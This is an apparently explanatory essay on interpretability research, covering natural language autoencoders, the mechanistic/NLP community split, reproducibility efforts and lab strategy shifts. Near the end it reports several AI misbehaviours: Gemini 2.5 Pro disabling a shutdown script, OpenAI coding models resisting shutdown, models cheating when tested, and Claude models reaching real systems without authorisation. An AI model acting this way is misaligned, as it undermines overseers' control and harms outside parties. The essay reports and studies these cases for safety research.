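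In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations contained information that it could not easily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader could replace the NLA for these questions.

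### Invented details

Many of the statements in NLA descriptions are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims, though some unsupported claims could be correct statements about the model's own processing, which the text would not mention. The descriptions were still very informative, since another LLM could use them to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

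An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how an NLA's description can be wrong and still help the reconstructor. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both resemble the right name, which may be enough to help.

Anthropic found that the share of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the share rose as reconstruction improved. They attribute part of the problem to the reward. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a description correctly rules out the last two. The remaining two average to zero, just as all four did, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true statement. Their alternative also gives the reconstructor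 a noisy copy of the activation. If the noise makes (1, 0) hard to distinguish from (0, 1), ruling out (0, 1) reduces the error. The alternative slowed the growth in false claims, but its reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) resembles Adebayo's sanity checks. Claude wrote deliberately false guesses for the first stage of training, for instance that a Latin American craft came from medieval Portugal. The resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained 68% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. Judges accepted only 0.7% of its claims, but they accepted just 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims, down from 21% before reconstruction training began. A good reconstruction score is therefore almost no evidence that a given sentence is true. The false guesses usually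 still quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may account for most of the reconstruction score.

Anthropic's larger NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. The text supports about 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for themes that recur across several tokens and to confirm them by other means. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a final phase of training in which an LLM rewarded true ones. They kept this phase short because longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague.

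### Identifying a state or explaining it

All these checks compare the description with the text that the model read. Auditors mostly care about claims about the model itself, such as that it is trying to avoid detection, and no text can confirm those. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't confirm them either. They imagine a description that first names the apologetic words that activate the state, then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

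An NLA's description only has to be enough to reproduce an activation. This requirement is similar to the sufficiency score in ERASER, which checked whether the selected words were enough to reproduce a prediction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows that reconstruction can depend on a phrase even when what the phrase says is false.

Anthropic has partly answered this with interventions. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The team replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The description had evidently captured something that influences the answer.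 Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the state might represent the instructions instead of a belief about rewards, since both would respond to the intervention in the same way. The evidence about faithfulness here also comes from the intervention, and auditors have to repeat it for each claim they care about.

The most direct test of these descriptions is whether they help someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve Claude's predictions for either of the two models they studied. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.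 Claude could not run experiments, so the result is weak evidence about whether NLAs are a useful source of hypotheses to test.

Bazzani and Mossing repeated the earlier hint experiment with an NLA. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. A judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy rose early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, whatever they changed. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

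## Why the research community split and partly rejoined

Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests of T5 in 2020 and Anthropic's tests of natural language autoencoders in 2026 addressed much the same worry. But for several years, researchers who called their work mechanistic interpretability and researchers who went to ACL conferences formed separate communities. They published in different places and often didn't know of each other's results.

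### From vision to language

Before 2018, many NLP researchers who analysed neural networks struggled to find an audience, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The BlackboxNLP workshop gave them one and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. By 2020, when ACL gave interpretability its own track, the subject had become an ordinary part of NLP.

Mechanistic interpretability started the same year in computer vision. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published Circuits, a series of illustrated articles on the website Distill. They read the weights connecting an image model's neurons to try to work out what the model computes. For example, they traced how neurons that detect curves feed into later neurons that detect more complex shapes.

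Olah has since said that many of his colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, distrusted saliency maps, and that a senior one told him "all interpretability is bullshit". He hoped a new name would get people like this colleague to give his work a second look.

He was addressing people who worked on images, as most machine learning researchers did. Saphra once counted references in papers from ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Someone who came to interpretability through image models had little reason to know about BlackboxNLP.

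GPT-3 then drew many researchers to language. Several people from the Circuits project moved to Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues published their framework for transformers in December 2021. Studying circuits had been a real departure in vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency, but it was much less of one in language because NLP researchers were already analysing neurons, probing hidden states and intervening on activations.

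Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research on language models appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers also discussed it on Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops. According to a 2024 talk by Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first academic conference papers to use the label "mechanistic" appeared at ICLR in 2023. Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects in GPT-2 also appeared there that year.

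### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By then it was hard to say what the label meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

- *Narrow technical*: research that finds a causal mechanism inside a network and so explains at least part of how it turns input into output. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads qualifies, because they described how two heads work together and tested what happens without them.
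- *Broad technical*: any research on a model's weights or activations. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe qualifies, although it only reads activations and changes nothing.
- *Narrow cultural*: any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community. The logit lens arguably qualifies, since nostalgebraist introduced it on LessWrong and that community took it up.
- *Broad cultural*: all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models. Even LIME qualifies, though it looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

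Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons and attention heads to study gender bias in GPT-2. Their work is therefore mechanistic in both technical senses, but not in the narrow cultural sense, because they came from NLP. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, remarked in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

Saphra and Wiegreffe use a similar criterion in their history. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if those authors have close ties to ACL. This is a sensible way to study two groups of people, but it means nobody can tell from a method alone which group it belongs to.

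Some researchers want a technical definition stricter than any of these, requiring an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. The induction-head explanation would not qualify, because it doesn't cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier Bs to predicting another B. The definition has not caught on, perhaps because it would exclude most of the early work that made the field popular.

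Neel Nanda, who wrote a widely read guide to mechanistic interpretability in 2022, instead avoided a strict definition. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. In his guide, he counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited the technique to Meng and colleagues' paper on ROME. He did not count ROME itself, which edits a model at places suggested by patching.

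*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) comes from explainable AI, a broader field that also covers models of images and tables. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They also observe that many researchers now class probing as mechanistic, although a probe on its own yields no algorithm. When they searched publication databases for "mechanistic interpretability", they missed relevant papers that don't use the term and found irrelevant ones from biology and engineering.

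Researchers now mostly use "mechanistic interpretability" in its broad technical sense. At the 2026 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers presented posters on linear probes. People who mean the original project of reverse-engineering a network now often call it "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability to avoid confusion.

### Complaints about reinvention

As mechanistic researchers began to publish in academic venues, NLP researchers complained on social media that they had seen much of this work before. "It's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again," Andreas wrote in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Zou, Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their representations, but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

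Others made more specific objections. Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed iterative nullspace projection, said that many of the claims in one post had already appeared in earlier papers. He strongly suspected that many of the post's findings didn't need its autoencoder. Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example from a 2014 paper on word vectors. He thought that LLMs were probably better at the task, but that the ability was not new. Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch researchers rediscover that models can arrange concepts along curved shapes.

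Some critics came from outside NLP. An anonymous poster argued that Anthropic would gain far more from engaging academics who had spent years on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, than from engaging LessWrong contributors. The suggestion was fair, since sparse autoencoders are also meant to recover a few active features from a list of numbers shorter than the list of possible features.

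Saphra and Wiegreffe quote fewer than ten such posts, enough to show that several well-known researchers were annoyed but not how common the feeling was. The complaints about the methods were mostly right. Vig and Geiger had used activation patching before Meng, Subramanian had trained sparse autoencoders to make word vectors readable, and attribution patching is a form of gradient times input.

Many NLP researchers, for their part, did not know that a second community was growing on forums they didn't read, and mechanistic researchers may have taken their absence as a lack of interest. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who followed them could miss nearly all of the BERT era.

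### What the newcomers thought was new

Olah says that when he started OpenAI's interpretability team, its goal was to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms". Elhage and colleagues compared this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Most BERT-era research had different aims, such as finding out whether a model's activations contain information about parts of speech, or which words the model relied on to predict a particular label.

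The aims differed but partly overlapped. Geiger and colleagues presented interchange interventions at BlackboxNLP in 2020 to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Belinkov had written about internal mechanisms in his 2018 doctoral thesis. But neither Geiger's group nor Belinkov set out to reverse-engineer an entire network, and few NLP researchers at the time would have thought it worth attempting.

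Mechanistic researchers can also reasonably claim better standards in studying attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have no obvious reason to favor them, acknowledge that mechanistic researchers more often use causal tests to support explanations based on attention patterns. They also credit the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of single heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

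Nanda's appeal to taste is harder to assess. It probably refers to a preference for analysing one behaviour as completely as possible, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects, over measuring many properties at once. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that mechanistic researchers defended such detailed analysis as giving deeper insight, but whether it did has to be judged from the results rather than from a shared taste.

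Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote the fullest history of the split, both belong to the NLP community, and Wiegreffe took part in the 2019 argument over attention. They discussed their paper with Nanda, Olah and Belinkov, and they are candid about what NLP gained from the newcomers. But they present the mechanistic side mostly through Nanda's guide and a few social media posts. Someone who had spent those years on the Alignment Forum might have written more about the ideas people developed there and less about the researchers those people failed to cite.

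Kowalska and Kwaśnicka rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for this part of the story, so they don't provide an independent check. They also change it slightly, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe for the claim that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead describe the common ground as social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools, and they associate the concern about catastrophe mainly with the mechanistic community.

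### Did fear of catastrophe divide them?

Many people took up mechanistic interpretability because they believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity and that understanding models could reduce the danger. This motive explains why they used forums set up by people worried about AI risk and why they were interested in deception. Some even argued against publishing interpretability results, since a better understanding of models might help companies build dangerous ones sooner, an argument that an ordinary NLP researcher would have found strange.

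Olah had a different reason for coining the term "mechanistic interpretability", which by his own account had to do with saliency maps. People who feared catastrophe also disagreed about the work. In 2023, posts on LessWrong questioned how useful mechanistic interpretability was, and one argued against almost every theory of how it would help. By 2024, Nanda was pleased that many people who used the term did not seem to identify with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early interest in AI risk.

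Concern about catastrophe explains who arrived and what they wanted to study, but not why they read so little of the existing research. People who believe the stakes are enormous have, if anything, more reason to look up what others have tried.

### Grants and training programmes

Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite funding as a factor in the split. They write that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, citing the grant pages of Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. They don't give yearly totals or compare the grants with what governments and companies spent on NLP interpretability. They support the existence of this funding well, but mostly assert its effect on the split.

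Training programmes may have contributed to the split. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which has support from a charity concerned with existential risk, has been a main way into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. A physicist or programmer who enters through MATS finds colleagues, mentors and a reading list in the mechanistic community, and may never meet anyone from ACL. This would produce a separate community even if nobody wanted one. Confirming this explanation would require comparing what MATS graduates and NLP doctoral students cite in their first papers.

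Money probably did more to draw NLP researchers to the label "mechanistic interpretability" than to drive the groups apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe write, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They also mention the free pizza that student societies at elite universities offer at discussions of AI risk. They may be underrating enthusiasm for the subject. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked incoming doctoral students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability, and Rush said he was not sure how that had happened. Professors who want good students would notice that interest even without a grant.

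### Forums and preprint rules

ACL used to bar authors from posting a preprint under their own names from one month before a submission deadline until they had a decision. The rule was meant to keep reviewing anonymous, but it was a serious nuisance in a field where a result could be out of date within months. Michael Saxon, an NLP researcher, linked it to the complaints about reinvention. He argued that LLM researchers ignored ACL research partly because ACL's rules made it harder for young researchers to publicise their papers than for those who published at machine learning conferences.

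ACL dropped the rule in 2024. If it had been the main obstacle, mechanistic researchers should have started to come. In their talk late that year, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations, though a few months may have been too short a time for habits to change. The rule also had not kept out everyone who wanted to come. In 2023, Nanda and others published a paper at BlackboxNLP on how a network trained on the moves of a board game represents the board.

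The rule also can't explain why people chose forums, since they could have posted to a preprint server at any time and skipped ACL. Forums are quicker, though, and readers respond within hours. A forum post also doesn't need a related-work section, since no reviewer will demand one. This is probably the simplest reason that so many posts left out earlier research, though nobody seems to have measured whether posts cite less of it than conference papers by the same authors.

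BlackboxNLP now accepts papers regardless of when they appeared as preprints. It also takes two-page abstracts of work that has appeared elsewhere, so mechanistic researchers can present there and still publish at another venue.

### The shock of large language models

All of NLP went through an upheaval in these years. In 2023, Gururaja and colleagues published interviews with 26 NLP researchers, who described some changes as part of a familiar cycle and others as unprecedented. In 2025, *Quanta Magazine* published an oral history, *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, in which researchers recalled how LLMs had overtaken the problems they worked on.

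Both are good evidence that LLMs unsettled NLP, but they cover the whole field and aren't meant to explain why its interpretability researchers and the mechanistic community grew apart. The dates also complicate any simple version of this explanation, because the Circuits researchers had turned to language a year before ChatGPT, and by then they already had their own name, goals and website.

LLMs made language models the most interesting thing to interpret for researchers of every background. Within a few years, people arrived from vision, physics and software engineering and brought habits from those fields. On this account, the communities never really split, because they had not been together before. Saphra's count of ICML references and the guides that start in 2021 both support this account. The evidence is circumstantial, but better than the evidence for any other single cause.

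### Access to weights and computing power

The communities' separation in the early years is hard to explain by company researchers' access to models that academics could not study. University researchers could have done the same early experiments. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers, and Wang and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which anyone can download and run on a laptop.

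Access to model weights became a real divide later, when Anthropic began publishing findings about its own commercial models. In 2025 it reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. At the line break before the second line of a couplet, features for words that could end that line were already active, and changing those features changed what the model wrote. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because they don't have Claude's weights.

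*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the result on open models, using publicly available transcoders instead of Anthropic's. Intervening on these models gave a curve of the same shape as Anthropic's. But none of the probes found the features central to the original explanation, those for the planned word at the line break. The paper concludes that reproducing the curve is not the same as reproducing the circuit.

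The open models were small, and planning of this kind may appear only in larger ones, so this failure doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. To find out, researchers would need to test models of more than 2.6 billion parameters, using either an open transcoder or a method that doesn't require one. They would also need more information about the original experiment. Anthropic had not reported how strongly it steered the model or how probable the words were beforehand, and its interactive charts did not give the numbers, so the replicators had to work out the settings themselves.

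The same intervention also led the researchers to different conclusions depending on which set of features they used. When they looked for features whose output directions resembled the planned word, they found ones that act close to the point where the model writes it, but when they traced attributions back from the output, they found features that looked like planning. An outsider with Claude's weights could check which description fits the original model.

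### Signs of rejoining

In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability. That year's BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Nanda conceded that his community's new interest in academic conferences had not extended to the NLP tracks and workshops on the same questions. He had put considerable effort into rewriting one of his studies for academic reviewers, hoping to interest more of them in the field.

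Mechanistic researchers then set up more meetings of their own, but they invited NLP researchers to help. The organisers of the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, in 2024, included Nanda; Atticus Geiger, who had presented interchange interventions at BlackboxNLP; and Mor Geva, known for her research on how transformers store facts in their MLPs. A series of meetings in New England began the same year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash "ultimately spurred a productive dialogue", and organiser lists like the ICML workshop's are probably the best evidence of that.

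The BlackboxNLP workshop received 75 submissions in its first year, 2018, and 99 in 2025, when it accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three papers from its shared task on circuits. That increase of a third is small compared with the growth of interest in language models, so most of the new research must have gone to other venues, including ACL's main conferences.

The workshop's content had changed much more than its numbers. Mechanistic interpretability came first in its list of 15 topics. The programme included a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a study of the side effects of ROME-style editing and two abstracts on using steering to make models less sycophantic. One of the three talks presented Circuit-Tracer, a software library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic.

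Other papers still covered linguistic questions, such as whether LLMs notice when a plural pronoun could refer to several groups of people, and how BERT and newer models choose Chinese classifiers, the small words that go between a number and a noun. One paper combined both traditions by steering Gemma 2 towards one reading or another of ambiguous phrases that begin with "with". In "saw the man with the telescope", for example, "with the telescope" can describe either the man or the seeing.

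The rejoining has been lopsided, however. NLP researchers adopted the mechanistic community's name and many of its tools, and opened their workshop to its topics. Mechanistic researchers took part in some of this but still discussed their work mainly in their own workshops and forums.

### The reproducibility track

The BlackboxNLP workshop added a special track to its 2026 meeting for papers that try to reproduce established results. The organisers gave two reasons in the call for papers: popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and some striking findings about BERT and GPT-2 may hold only for particular datasets or models. They called such checks a great service to the field but admitted that they are hard to publish.

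In a related Reproducibility Challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) suggested four ways to re-examine a paper:

- Compare the method with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones.
- Remove parts of the method one at a time, to see which of them produce the reported gain.
- Try it on other models, tasks or software.
- Measure the outcome differently, for example by testing whether people find the method useful in practice.

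These would have been good suggestions in 2019. Zhang and Bowman compared probes with untrained networks, and Hewitt and Liang used random labels, for much the same reason as the first suggestion. But the organisers take their examples from both communities, citing the BERT illusion of 2021 and two LessWrong posts, one on sparse autoencoder errors and one, co-written by Nanda, on why activation oracles are hard to use.

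They also cite *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* by Méloux and colleagues. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. An interpretability method that produces an explanation for a random network gives a similar false positive.

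The challenge explicitly welcomed negative results, and its organisers presented it as a way to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity. This is tactful, and probably wise if they want the original researchers to cooperate. But it may be a little optimistic, because if a method explains a random network as well as a trained one, its earlier results need questioning.

It is too early to tell whether the track has changed how anyone works, because entries were due at the end of July and BlackboxNLP (2026) notified authors in September. If it had a lasting effect, new papers outside the workshop would report a random baseline without a reviewer asking for one. The track can also do little to check results like the rhyming experiment, because entrants can rerun only what they have access to.

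### Company laboratories, start-ups and assessors

While the two communities drew closer, much of the most visible research moved into companies. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini, and the start-up Goodfire published its study of neurons in Qwen. The eight organisers of BlackboxNLP that year all had university posts, and none worked at a major AI laboratory, though one also worked for a smaller company.

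The companies do share some of their tools. For example, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders for open models, which allowed Lek and colleagues to test them. Researchers can also use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service mentioned in the generalisation theme of the Reproducibility Challenge, to run experiments on the internals of large open models without owning the hardware. This helps with the shortage of computing power, but not with models whose developers keep the weights secret.

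A few outsiders now work inside the companies as embedded assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six members of METR access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November through agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

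None of the five agreements is with a university group. Interpretability is well represented, since Transluce and Goodfire specialise in tools for understanding models, but Goodfire is an awkward choice to independently assess a company that had reportedly discussed buying it. An assessor with enough access could settle questions that academics cannot, such as whether a finding about a commercial model holds up against a random baseline. For that, the companies would have to include replication in the agreed scope and let assessors publish failed replications.

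## How usefulness became the test of interpretability

Companies that pay for interpretability research will eventually ask how it is useful to them. NLP researchers had already faced a similar question at their own conferences, where critics complained that papers analysing models rarely helped anyone build better ones. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) investigated whether this complaint was fair.

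### Counting citations and asking colleagues

Mosbach and colleagues counted a paper as interpretability and analysis research if it was meant to give a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. The number of such papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the steepest rise among the tracks compared.

The team built a graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from the two conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. To compare tracks, they used the citation success index, the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. The index limits the effect of a single heavily cited paper. If three papers in one track have 2, 5 and 200 citations and three in another have 4, 6 and 7, the first track has the higher average, 69 against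 about 6. But its papers win only four of the nine possible pairings, so its index is 44%. For papers from 2023, interpretability had an index of 57.1% against machine translation, a modest lead. Only the ethics and LLM tracks did better than interpretability that year.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, which was not unusual compared with other tracks. This result also depends on a classifier. The conferences record each paper's track, but for all other papers Mosbach and colleagues had to predict it from the title and abstract. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.61, partly because many papers would fit several tracks. It was better at separating interpretability from other work, with accuracies of 78.1% and 87.8% on two further test sets. The team also checked its findings on papers with known tracks.

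A citation doesn't always show influence, so Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield. These often cite interpretability research. Semantic Scholar, the database behind the graph, marks some citations as highly influential, and 22 of the 50 papers had at least one such citation to interpretability work. The team concluded that interpretability findings probably don't drive the most influential work in NLP, even though that work acknowledges them. To measure influence beyond the most cited papers, they examined 456 papers strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of those from outside the subfield proposed new methods.

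That answers the charge that analysis never leads to anything reasonably well, though partly because the definition is broad. Some of these new methods reduce bias in models and cite datasets for measuring stereotypes, which have little in common with probes or circuits.

The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all (133) thought it important, and most thought that NLP could have progressed without it over the previous five years, but more slowly. They valued it most for research on bias, where 72% called it very important, and on reasoning, where 63% did. However, 31% said it was not important for engineering LLMs. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. This may be because they know the field better, or because outsiders read only its outstanding papers while insiders also read the average ones.

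People who answer a survey about interpretability probably care about it already. About 41% of the respondents were doctoral students, and only five were full professors. The citation analysis started from two conferences and left out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences and the forums, so it is a poor measure of the mechanistic community's influence. One respondent objected that the questions were about whether interpretability has some value, when people with limited time need to know whether it is the best thing to work on. Much of the later argument has been about that second question.

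When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not lead to action. Others rejected the premise, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

### Judging research by what people do with it

In 2026, Orgad and colleagues turned the complaint into a criterion. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. For example, a developer might remove some training data, or a doctor might stop trusting a certain kind of diagnosis. The paper's twelve authors included Mosbach, as well as Wallace and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the 2019 argument over attention.

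They rate actionability on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely a paper specifies the action, and *validation* is how well it shows that the action works. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that is active on requests for help with cyberattacks. Writing that this "could inform safety research" is low on both scales. Specifying the layer, the threshold and what should happen to a flagged request makes the proposal concrete, but validating it requires testing it on realistic traffic and counting the attacks it catches and the innocent users it blocks.

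Orgad and colleagues put model editing with ROME high on both scales. They put Wang's circuit for indirect objects low on both, along with Geva's account of MLPs as memories that match keys to values. Their checklist for a new project has six steps:

- Name the problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
- Decide who the findings are for, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
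- State what those people could do differently.
- Carry out the proposed action and measure its effects.
- Use large models and real data.
- Count the project as a success if it beats standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across settings and random seeds, does no damage elsewhere, and gives its audience explanations they can use.

The last step is the strictest, as *AxBench* showed for steering. Few papers have to pass it, because reviewers will accept a new method without an application and may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

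Orgad and colleagues don't expect every paper to meet this standard at once, and they call exploratory work imperative. This is their reply to the objection that the standard would have ruled out a lot of good research. Geva, for example, proposed no action when describing how MLPs work, but the description helped lead later researchers to model editing. Orgad and colleagues also argue that bigger models won't make interpretability unnecessary, because hallucination, bias and vulnerability to attack have persisted as models grew, and ordinary tests detect these failures without explaining them.

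The weakest part of their case is the claim that practical success is evidence that a finding is real. ROME's edits succeeded even at layers where causal tracing had not located the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would pass a test of usefulness while explaining nothing about the model. An application may succeed for reasons unrelated to the finding, though a failure should still make researchers doubt it.

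### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had by then reorganised its own work around practical results. In a post of December 2025, the team gave two main reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested and cheating on tasks, and the team was disappointed with how little progress anyone had made towards reverse-engineering a whole network. Nanda had been moving towards this position for some time. Introducing an interview with him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

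Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles. Features overlap, sometimes across layers. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that has so far persisted. When researchers remove one component, others compensate, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models now also write long chains of reasoning, call tools and take many turns, so there is much more computation to explain. The team suspects that a network has some readable structure that accounts for the main causes of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team's successes had come from the readable structure.

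The post proposes that researchers start from a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) turn out well, instead of attempting full reverse engineering. They then choose a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post advises researchers to ask in advance whether success on the task would change their minds about the larger goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every serious deception.

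A proxy task can also test understanding. One team can train a hidden goal into a model and have another team try to find it. Or researchers can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop some behaviour, then make the change.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Examining the activations of such a large model would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers read its written reasoning instead. The model appeared to be confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. Ending the investigation there was sensible for Gemini, but another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally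 resisted shutdown despite the clarification.

The team's main example of how not to do research was its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, largely comparing how accurately and how sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team could learn little from better scores about whether the features were useful. It learned far more by comparing sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on a real task. It still regards them as a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, but not powerful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

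Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answers "Maybe?" and concedes that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse engineering. It calls reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone else to stop, but it wants more researchers to move towards practical work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers on pragmatic interpretability, and its page on *Reverse engineering* gives 100 to 200 for that older programme. These rough estimates fit the team's impression that most of its colleagues had not yet made the change.

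### Anthropic's change of strategy

Anthropic had been the strongest supporter of the ambitious programme. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim as something like "a highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had moved substantially away from that aim over the previous year. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text was turning out to be feasible.

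Much of Lindsey's explanation is that the company now needs monitors that read activations, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Investigators judging such a case would want to know whether the model had recognised that its targets were real, which a transcript may not reveal.

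The team's new priorities are to detect misalignment that a model does not express in words, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that put activations into words, but Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution is justified, because natural language autoencoders produce many false details.

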